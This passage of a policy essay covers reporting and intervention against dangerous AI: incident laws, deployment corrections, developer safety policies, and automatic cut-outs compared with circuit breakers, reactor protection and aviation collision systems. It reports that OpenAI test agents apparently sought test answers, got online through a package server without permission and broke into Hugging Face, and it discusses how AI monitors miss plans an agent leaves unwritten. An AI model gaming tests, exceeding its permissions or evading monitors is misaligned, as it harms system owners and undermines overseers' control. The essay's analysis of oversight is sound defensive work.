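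The event also probably fell outside all of the laws above. Opening files injures nobody, so the American definitions would cover it only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way those laws describe. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report to an American state agency, not to Australia. Reporting rules for agents that can reach other people's computers also need to require notice to the owner of any system an agent enters. OpenAI told CBS News that since the Hugging Face breach it had continued reviewing its models' activity and notified affected organisations, but a company with no duty to send such notices can choose when to send them.

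### The school shooting in British Columbia

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user over conversations about violence. Staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account. They considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the user carried out a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

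The flag concerned a dangerous user rather than a dangerous system, so withdrawing the model would have been the wrong response. Closing the account didn't protect anyone outside ChatGPT. The reporting laws don't cover such a case. The 24-hour duty in the American laws applies to critical safety incidents, which don't include a user describing violence to a chatbot that works normally.

After the shooting, the Canadian government called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and pressed them for changes. OpenAI then loosened its test so that staff can refer a user to the police even if the conversations don't reveal a target, a method and a time. It also set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and promised to get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI said it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge user under the new test. These were voluntary commitments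 that the company can revise, not legal duties.

Most of the additional referrals under the looser test will concern people who would have harmed nobody, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. This is the base-rate effect described earlier. A wrong referral can bring the police to someone's door because of a short story or a bad night. The looser test may still be justified, but nobody can judge that without knowing how many users OpenAI refers and what the police find.

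### Do fast deadlines produce poor reports?

Some opponents of SB 53 objected to its whole approach. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A narrower objection is to the speed of reporting. Three days after an incident, engineers may not know whether the model acted unprompted or at a user's direction, or whether the logs are complete. If they have to explain the event anyway, they may guess, and the company may then feel bound to defend the guess. The people writing the report are often also trying to contain the incident.

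Under staged reporting, the developer sends a short early notice of what it has observed and a full account later. The EU's DORA rules for financial firms work this way. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the last update.

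The American laws already require very little in the first report. In Illinois the 72-hour report consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of these laws requires a causal analysis within three days, though the objection would be strong against one that did. The state laws also prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest early mistake shouldn't lead to a fine on that ground.

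The three states' rules are weak on follow-up. A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, so it can send a few lines and nothing else. Signatories of the EU's code must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York could require follow-up without a new statute, because its office may consider requiring further information after an incident.

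Some early notices will be false alarms, but a false alarm costs little if it doesn't interrupt the deployment. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, a notice that takes $5,000 worth of staff time is worthwhile if a correct flag averts more than about $57,000 in damage, compared with $23 million for a suspension. This supports a lower threshold for reporting than for intervening. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent a notice in August listing which files the agent had opened and when, and saying that it didn't yet know why. The Australian government could then have started checking its own logs and closing the hole while OpenAI investigated.

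No one yet knows whether 72-hour reports are worse than 15-day reports. The laws in New York and Illinois apply only from January 2027. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the law requires it to be anonymised and aggregated. To answer the question, an agency would have to compare each first notice with the final account and publish how often the first notice was wrong.

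## The range of measures, from rate limits to withdrawal

Reporting a dangerous AI system to the authorities doesn't reduce the danger until someone restricts the system or the people using it. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues called such restrictions "deployment corrections". They drew heavily on a list of measures by Shevlane and colleagues, and modelled the procedure for applying them on a US government guide to computer security incidents. Their main addition was a plan for AI developers to prepare the measures in advance and match them to the threat, so that other users lose as little as possible.

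### Six measures compared

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared the measure beforehand.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Speed | Precision | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer, host or operator | Seconds if automated | High for one known user, low if the account belongs to an operator | Small for a single user, large for an operator's customers |
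| Limit rates | Developer, host or operator | Minutes | Low, unless the limit applies only to suspects | Delays and stalled agents |
| Remove a capability or tool | Developer, or the operator for tools it connected | Minutes for a tool, weeks for retraining | High if the danger depends on that function | Everyone loses the function |
| Restrict to vetted users | Developer or host | Minutes if the list exists | Medium | Everyone off the list loses access |
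| Revert to an older model | Developer, host or operator | Minutes to hours | Medium | Weaker results, and some products break |
| Shut down completely | Developer or host | Minutes | None | All dependent work stops |

Suspending an account works best when the danger comes from one person the developer can identify. It works less well when the developer's customer is an operator. If a visitor to a clinic's website uses its chatbot to plan an attack, the developer may see only the clinic's account, and suspending that account cuts off every patient. To stop only the visitor, the developer needs the clinic to check who its users are and share what it knows.

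A rate limit can cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users, or applications built on a model. It works best against harms that grow with volume. A propaganda campaign that needs 100,000 messages a day becomes much weaker at 1,000, unless its organisers spread the work over many accounts. A rate limit does little to stop someone who needs only a single recipe for a pathogen.

To remove a capability, a developer can filter the model's answers, stop customers from training it further on their own data, or disconnect it from web browsers and other software. A developer can disconnect a tool quickly, but taking knowledge out of the model is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Blocking a tool also helps only if the model cannot get around the block. The OpenAI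 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no permission to use the internet, but they got online through a server that supplied them with software packages.

Developers already combine filters with vetted access. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), filters guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company can exempt trusted users from them. A developer that compiles its list of trusted users during an emergency will probably leave out someone who needs access, so it has to decide beforehand which operators to include. Vetted access also depends on the security of the vetted accounts. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, "Company C" considers keeping its model available to vetted customers while it fights off an attack, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

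Reverting to an older model keeps most work going. If somebody used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues propose that the developer leave safety-critical customers on the current model and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. This fails if the older model has the same weakness, in which case the developer may have to withdraw several versions. An operator's product may also not work on the older model if the operator has never tried it there.

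Full shutdown can mean taking a model off the market, cutting the power to the computers that run it, or deleting it. A developer can reverse the first two, but not the deletion of every copy. The developer can also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve. The AI Kill Switch Act has fewer steps, from slowdown to shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few other products depended on either system by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is part of many other products, where a shutdown could cost lives or send customers to a competitor.

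The six measures don't form a strict order of severity. A filter on one topic may be less burdensome and more effective than a rate limit on everything, and a developer can apply several measures at once. How much damage a measure must prevent to be justified depends on the share of flags that are correct, as the earlier worked example showed.

### Preparing to act

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. During *preparation*, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, sets triggers, decides who may act and agrees on fallbacks with its customers. During *monitoring*, it collects data and sorts alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as authorised security tests, and false alarms. During *execution*, it warns the authorities, judges how serious the incident is, applies the measure and moves customers to their fallbacks. During *recovery*, it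 repairs and tests the model, restores service and looks for the cause.

They recommend giving this work to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock. The team should also be able to act when no preset trigger has fired, because nobody can list every failure in advance.

Companies have since adopted parts of this plan. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Amazon's policy provides for quick escalation when users find a way around a model's safeguards, and Microsoft's provides for monitoring and for releasing some models first to trusted users. The companies may not have taken these ideas from O'Brien and colleagues, since cybersecurity teams had worked in similar ways for years.

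### What a contract allows

A contract clause that lets developers cut off access, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, could also protect them when they do so. Developers can also forbid high-stakes uses in their usage policies and ban customers who break the rule, but they first have to know who their customers are and what they do. By 2023, OpenAI had already used its control over access to block users in Italy and to withdraw its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

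An operator that buys access to a model through a cloud company may have its main contract with that company. The developer might then need the cloud company's help to restrict that operator alone. Without that help, the developer could only restrict the model for all the cloud company's customers. Developers and cloud companies should therefore agree on procedures for such cases beforehand.

Such contracts can remove the need for the operator's consent, but they don't normally make intervention mandatory, because a clause that allows a developer to suspend a hospital's access doesn't require it to do so. To create a duty, the clause would have to name the trigger and the measure, and somebody would have to be able to enforce it. The hospital has little reason to enforce a suspension of its own access, and a patient who might be harmed isn't a party to the contract. A mandatory rule therefore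 probably needs a regulator or a court to enforce it.

### How OpenAI responded to its own warnings

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well they could attack computer systems, and were apparently looking for the answers. They were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged messages through OpenAI's package server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the escalation failures that came before the breach.

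In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought the package server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. OpenAI then restarted the tests. The response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. By 8 July the agents were online and communicating again.

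Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began to stop the tests only after its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting. It linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The account of those early failures comes largely from OpenAI's own investigation. Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May, the first response in early July and the alert that stopped the tests.

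OpenAI then isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. It also began requiring that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well against unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

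The most important change for escalation is a 30-minute rule. When one of the most severe alerts reaches the staff on duty, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before this rule, in early July, uncertainty had allowed the tests to continue. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, and it eventually wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems. The 30-minute rule is close to a mandatory intervention, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

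A false alarm under this rule wastes some of OpenAI's computing time and may frustrate its researchers. In a hospital, the same rule could interrupt patients' care, so a version for deployed systems might start with a milder measure after 30 minutes, such as disconnecting the model from other software.

### Pausing development and restricting deployed systems

OpenAI's pauses affected models in training and testing. The company says the incident didn't change the functions or availability of its products. Those products also had protections that the test models lacked. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. The most dangerous activity happened where there were no customers to cut off, so a rule limited to deployed products would not have covered it.

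Anthropic's pause in November 2026 also concerned future models. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It used the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help develop their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security risk had prompted the delay in training, so by his account the company chose to slow down without a flag triggering the decision.

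In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A pause in development slows the developer's work and may delay products customers were hoping for. A hospital that already uses an older model can keep using it, but the pause doesn't make that model safer. The pauses of 2026 are therefore evidence that developers will interrupt their own work, but much weaker evidence that they would cut off paying customers without an outside order.

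Even the cost to the developer is uncertain. Amodei described the delays as costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and one rise in its share price can't show that a longer pause would cost little.

### What published safety policies require

Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contained conditions for halting deployment plans. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. OpenAI left the final decision to its leadership, who could accept the remaining risks.

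Most of these conditions govern whether to release a model, which is easier to decide than whether to withdraw one that customers already use. Anthropic's policy at the time was unusually explicit about withdrawal. Under it, Anthropic would "de-deploy" a model and replace it with a less capable one if the model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not provide them or an adequate temporary substitute.

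Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

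Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Its policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add a second justification. Because reaching a threshold could lead to a costly pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. Developers have the same incentive when they must report incidents.

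The old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression of a firm promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept.

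The collective action argument is strongest for long pauses in development, which give competitors time to move ahead, and much weaker for a short restriction on one deployed system. A developer that disconnects a flagged model from customers' email for two days loses some revenue but hardly any of its technical lead. Anthropic could therefore remain free to decide on long pauses and still bind itself to narrow restrictions after certain flags.

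Anthropic still promises some things regardless of what its competitors do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months, and have a third party check every year whether it has followed its main procedures. Its more ambitious safety goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to pause. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it couldn't meet its unconditional promises.

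These policies also differ from the safety frameworks that California can enforce with fines. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

### When the weights are already public

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot see or refuse the requests that people make to their own copies. Deleting the developer's copy does not affect the other copies. People can also retrain their copies to answer questions that the original refused.

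A leak of one company's model can even force another company to withdraw its own. In the story of Company C, a competitor's model weights have leaked, and attackers use that model to devise prompts that get past Company C's filters. Company C can't fix the filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model from everyone.

A few measures remain after a model is released for download. Websites can delete the file, which makes it harder for new users to find but doesn't affect existing copies. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which matters most if it is too large for ordinary hardware, but they first have to find out what their customers are running. A government can order operators to stop using it. Honest operators would obey, but they are the least likely to misuse the model, so the order could burden them without removing the main danger.

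Defenders can also use the released model to prepare for attacks. Company C trains its detection systems against a copy of the leaked model, then retests its own model before restoring service. Software companies could also use a released model to look for weaknesses in their products before attackers find them. These preparations take time and help little against a harm that no software update can fix, such as a new pathogen.

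The most effective decisions come before release. A developer can open a model to a small group first, keep the weights private, or protect them better against theft. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous models aim for security that could stop even state-backed thieves, but it hasn't committed to reaching that level unilaterally. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including ones with public weights, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. A rule that applies only after deployment would come too late to restrict copies of the public-weight models.

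## Cut-outs that act without a human decision

OpenAI's 30-minute rule still depends on someone on duty to pause a dangerous activity. Thirty minutes is far too long when a reactor overheats or two airliners are on a collision course, so engineers have automated at least part of the decision. Decades of use have shown when this automation works and when it makes things worse.

### Halting a stock market

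American exchanges stop trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below its previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day and don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onward. A computer checks the index every second, and nobody has to approve a halt.

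The exchanges took decades to arrive at these numbers, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Their first rules, which followed the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the index fell by set numbers of points, equal at the time to 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. In October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading and a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. The industry considered these halts unjustified, so the exchanges switched to percentages and raised the first threshold to 10%. They lowered it to 7% after May 2010, when the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt.

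The current rules had their first real test in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 triggered the 7% halt four times in ten days. The MWCB Working Group found that all the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and that prices then became steadier. WFE, the exchanges' industry association, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Both favourable findings come from exchanges judging their own rule, and neither study could show what would have happened on those days without a halt.

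One market, the futures exchange CME, wasn't connected to the automatic system. It halted trading manually after hearing of each automatic halt on a conference call, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during those delays.

The main objection to circuit breakers is the "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study in which Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors modelled a market with and without a breaker. In the model, the breaker made prices more volatile as the market neared the threshold. Trading data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 showed the same pattern. However, a steeply falling market is usually volatile anyway, so the data alone can't show how much of the volatility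 the breaker caused.

The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 before turning back, and stopped falling at 12.18% on 16 March. But a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely, so two near misses don't rule it out. WFE has better evidence, because it found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But the halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, which left almost no trading to study.

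China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. When the first halt ended on 4 January, investors rushed to sell before the market could close, and it closed seven minutes later, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Three days later the market was open for only 14 minutes before it closed for the day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. It admitted that the breaker had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of Finland's central bank. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices, though not every study of those days finds a magnet effect.

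The distance between the thresholds may explain part of the difference. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in for the day, whereas the American index could fall another 13 points after its first halt before that happened. Chen also argues that a threshold should reflect how much a market normally moves, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts.

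### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as power, pressure and the flow of cooling water. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the American nuclear regulator, describes a design with four separate channels, each with its own sensors:

1. Each channel compares its reading with a preset limit.
2. If the reading reaches the limit, that channel votes to shut down.
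3. If at least two of the four channels vote to shut down over the same quantity, circuit breakers open.
4. The magnets that hold up the control rods lose power, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

A high pressure reading on one channel and a low water flow reading on another don't trigger a shutdown, because both votes must concern the same quantity.

Each channel uses electricity to signal that conditions are normal, so the reactor shuts down if the protection system loses power. The system's sensors are separate from those that staff and computers use to run the plant, so a fault in the ordinary controls can't also cut off its readings.

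If either of two channels could shut the reactor down, a single faulty sensor would cause an unnecessary shutdown. If both had to agree, a single faulty sensor could prevent a necessary one. Requiring two out of three channels to agree avoids both problems. A fourth channel lets engineers take one out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three system.

Good sensors don't help if everything downstream depends on the same part. A risk analysis of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland attributed 33% of the expected frequency of core melts to accidents in which the reactor failed to shut down when it should have. In the most important sequence, the sensors correctly signaled for a shutdown, but the circuit breakers failed to open. American rules now require this type of plant to have a second, independent shutdown system, and Calvert Cliffs added one that cuts the power at a different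 point.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each detector misses 1% of real dangers and trips falsely in 5% of safe situations. A two-out-of-three system misses a danger only if at least two detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two detectors can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. For false trips the same formula gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

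| Shutdown requires | Real dangers missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any two of four | 0.0004% | 1.4% |

A two-out-of-three rule is the smallest arrangement here that reduces both kinds of error. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployments, it would still stop about 72 harmless ones in each round.

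The benefit of using three detectors depends on their errors being independent. If a tenth of each detector's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a shared software flaw, the system misses about 0.12% of dangers, four times as many as before, and falsely trips 1.1% of the time. Adding more detectors can't bring the misses below 0.1%, because the shared cause affects the new ones too. If all errors are shared, three detectors are no better than one.

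AI monitors are especially likely to share errors. If a developer builds three monitors on the same language model, or trains them on the same examples of misuse, they will probably miss the same things. For example, if nearly all the training examples were in English, all three may overlook a dangerous request in Welsh. Monitors built on different models can also fail together if they read only an agent's written reasoning, because none of them can detect a harmful plan that the agent doesn't write down.

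Deliberate attacks make this worse. Nobody is trying to fool a reactor's pressure gauge, but people who want to misuse an AI model may try thousands of prompts until one gets past every monitor. Each monitor's 1% miss rate in ordinary tests is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will miss an attack.

A developer can check for shared errors by running its monitors on the same 10,000 dangerous examples. If each monitor misses 100 and their errors are independent, any two should share about one miss. If they share 50, the second monitor adds much less protection than the table suggests. Combining monitors that measure different things would help more, such as one that reads messages and one that counts connections to outside computers. The connection counter works regardless of what the agents write. A counter with an automatic block might have stopped OpenAI's agents at the package server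 in July 2026, before they reached Hugging Face.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Most airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the pilots 48 seconds before that point and announces an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. The pilots should respond within five seconds, without asking the controller for permission.

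TCAS is therefore only partly automatic. It chooses the manoeuvre but a pilot flies it, so the system relies on pilots to follow its instruction without second-guessing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes what happened on 1 July 2002 when one crew didn't follow the instruction from its onboard collision-avoidance system. A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his telephone line.

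At 21:34:49 the controller noticed the conflict and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew had followed its own training. The DHL manual told pilots to follow TCAS, while the Russian aircraft's manual described obeying air traffic control as "the most important tool" for avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions. The DHL crew reported its TCAS instruction over the radio 13 seconds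 before the collision, when he was busy at the other screen.

German investigators recommended that TCAS take priority and that it also send its instructions to controllers' screens. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted the priority rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. But the rule doesn't ensure that pilots will comply. In 2011 the crew of a small jet over Switzerland abandoned a TCAS climb to obey a controller's instruction to descend, and passed an Airbus with only 50 feet of vertical separation and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Investigators could find no explanation for the experienced crew's decision, according to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*.

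### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Despite Überlingen, people should not always give way to machines. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the aircraft's nose if a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Unlike TCAS, MCAS moved part of the tail itself without waiting for the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

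On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to FAA (2020), each command moved the tail by a fixed amount regardless of the tail's position, so repeated commands added up to more than the pilots could overcome with the control column alone. The two crashes killed 346 people (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*).

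The design relied on pilots to recognise a false activation and correct it. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. As early as 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, according to a congressional investigation cited by CBS News. After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure that again relied on the pilots' response, and the second crash came four months later.

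Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors. It also limited MCAS to one activation per event and a force that pilots can always counter. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong, so it switches MCAS off. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains. The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable failure of this system no longer depend on how quickly the crew reacts.

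A developer who cites human override as a safeguard for an AI cut-out should have to pass a test that measures how long real staff take to notice and undo a false activation. The test should preferably take place on a busy night, with no warning to the staff.

### Conditions for automatic action

The need for speed is a reason to want a machine to act, but it doesn't show that the machine will act well. These cases suggest five conditions for relying on one.

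The trigger needs a measurable variable. Instruments can check the S&P 500 or the pressure in a reactor every second. In AI, requests per hour, money spent and connections to unapproved addresses are easy to count, but a monitor can only estimate a user's intentions. Thresholds also need regular revision, as the American exchanges discovered. A cap of 1,000 requests an hour may be generous this year but obstruct ordinary customers next year, once they run more agents.

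The system must have a *known safe state*. For a reactor this is shutdown, and for MCAS it is being switched off while the flight continues. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, so plants have water pumps that start automatically. An AI cut-out may similarly need an automatic fallback. If it stops the software that sorts a hospital's urgent messages, the messages should go straight to a nurse instead of waiting in an unread queue.

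The system needs independent sensors, for the reasons given above. Its links to the machinery it controls should also be independent, because even three perfect monitors won't help if an agent can alter the program that is supposed to stop it.

Mistakes must be *easy to reverse*. A 15-minute trading halt does most investors little harm, and in March 2020 American options exchanges could cancel some 5,000 trades that went through after the halts began. A stop that leaves a patient without treatment is much harder to reverse. Short stops also give people less reason to rush. An operator that receives a rate limit and expects a full suspension next might run a week's work in an hour, much as Chinese investors hurried to sell.

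Finally, everyone must know *which order prevails*. The Überlingen collision supports following the machine, while the 737 MAX crashes support letting the pilots overrule it. But TCAS had better information than MCAS, because it used signals exchanged by both aircraft and MCAS relied on one faulty sensor. A machine's order should prevail only where testing has shown that the machine is more reliable, in the time available, than the person it overrides.

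For AI, a cut-out may also conflict with the operator's own software. Many operators run software that restarts a program whenever it stops. If a developer's cut-out halts an agent, this software may treat the halt as a crash and launch a new copy. Other operators automatically send failed requests to a competing company's model, which might answer a request that the cut-out blocked. To prevent this, a cut-out should send a distinct signal that means "stopped for safety", and the contract should require the operator's software not to restart the agent or redirect the request when it receives that signal.

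### Automatic blocks on deployed AI

Developers already use automatic blocks, such as the rate limits and weapons filters described earlier, mostly for small decisions. OpenAI's plan to automate shutdowns for severe problems would go further. The plan is a reasonable place to start, at least for training runs, because no customer depends on a run and the developer can usually resume it from a saved copy.

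The last column of this table applies the five conditions to several possible blocks. These are judgements, not test results.

| Automatic block | Evidence it uses | Cost of a mistake | Suitable for automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on requests | A count | Users wait | Yes, with exceptions for emergency services |
| Filter on answers about weapons | An estimate from the text | A user loses an answer | Yes, because the possible harm is so large |
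| Cutting an agent's internet access | Connections to unapproved addresses | Tasks stall | Usually, if the agent has no half-finished work online |
| Halting an agent midway through a task | An estimate of its behaviour | Half-finished changes remain | Only with a plan for closing the task |
| Withdrawing a model from everyone | Often incomplete or disputed | All dependent work stops | Rarely |

Automatically stopping a system is safest where the system only produces text. If a filter wrongly interrupts an answer about bacteria, a student has to look in a textbook instead. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may not have time for that, so a developer's list of trusted users should include medical staff.

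Stopping an agent partway through a task that changes other systems may leave things worse than either finishing the task or never starting it. If a cut-out stops an agent after it has cancelled a patient's old drug but before it has ordered the new one, the patient is left without either drug. If the cut-out stops an agent that has paid a supplier's invoice but hasn't recorded the payment, the agent may pay the invoice again when the operator restarts it.

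Database engineers have long dealt with this problem by grouping changes into transactions, in which either every step takes effect or none does. Operators can use the same method for prescriptions and invoices in their own records. It doesn't work for an email that has already gone out or a machine that has already moved. For such tasks, the operator has to decide in advance where an agent may safely stop and what should happen if it stops elsewhere.

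A cut-out can let the agent reach the next safe point before halting it. This suits an agent that has become unreliable, but it gives a dangerous agent longer to do damage. It is better to cut off the agent at once and have a separate, simple program restore the old prescription or alert a pharmacist. That program shouldn't use the same model, since whatever went wrong with the agent could affect it too. If no such program exists, the safer automatic response may be to block the agent from starting new tasks and call a person to deal with the task in progress.

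## Rules that bypass the person in charge: banks and hospitals

A cut-out can stop an agent within seconds, but people will still make most decisions about flagged AI systems, and those in charge often wait too long to act. Banking and medicine have both tried to prevent such delays. American law requires bank supervisors to act once a bank's capital falls below set levels. Many hospitals let a nurse call an emergency team without asking the treating doctor.

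### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Deposit Insurance Fund. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses that fund to repay customers of failed banks, generally up to $250,000 each.

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused supervisors of noticing trouble and doing too little about it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 1991 that supervisors should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases it sampled. The supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks. In December 1991 Congress responded with a rule called prompt corrective action, which took away part of that discretion.

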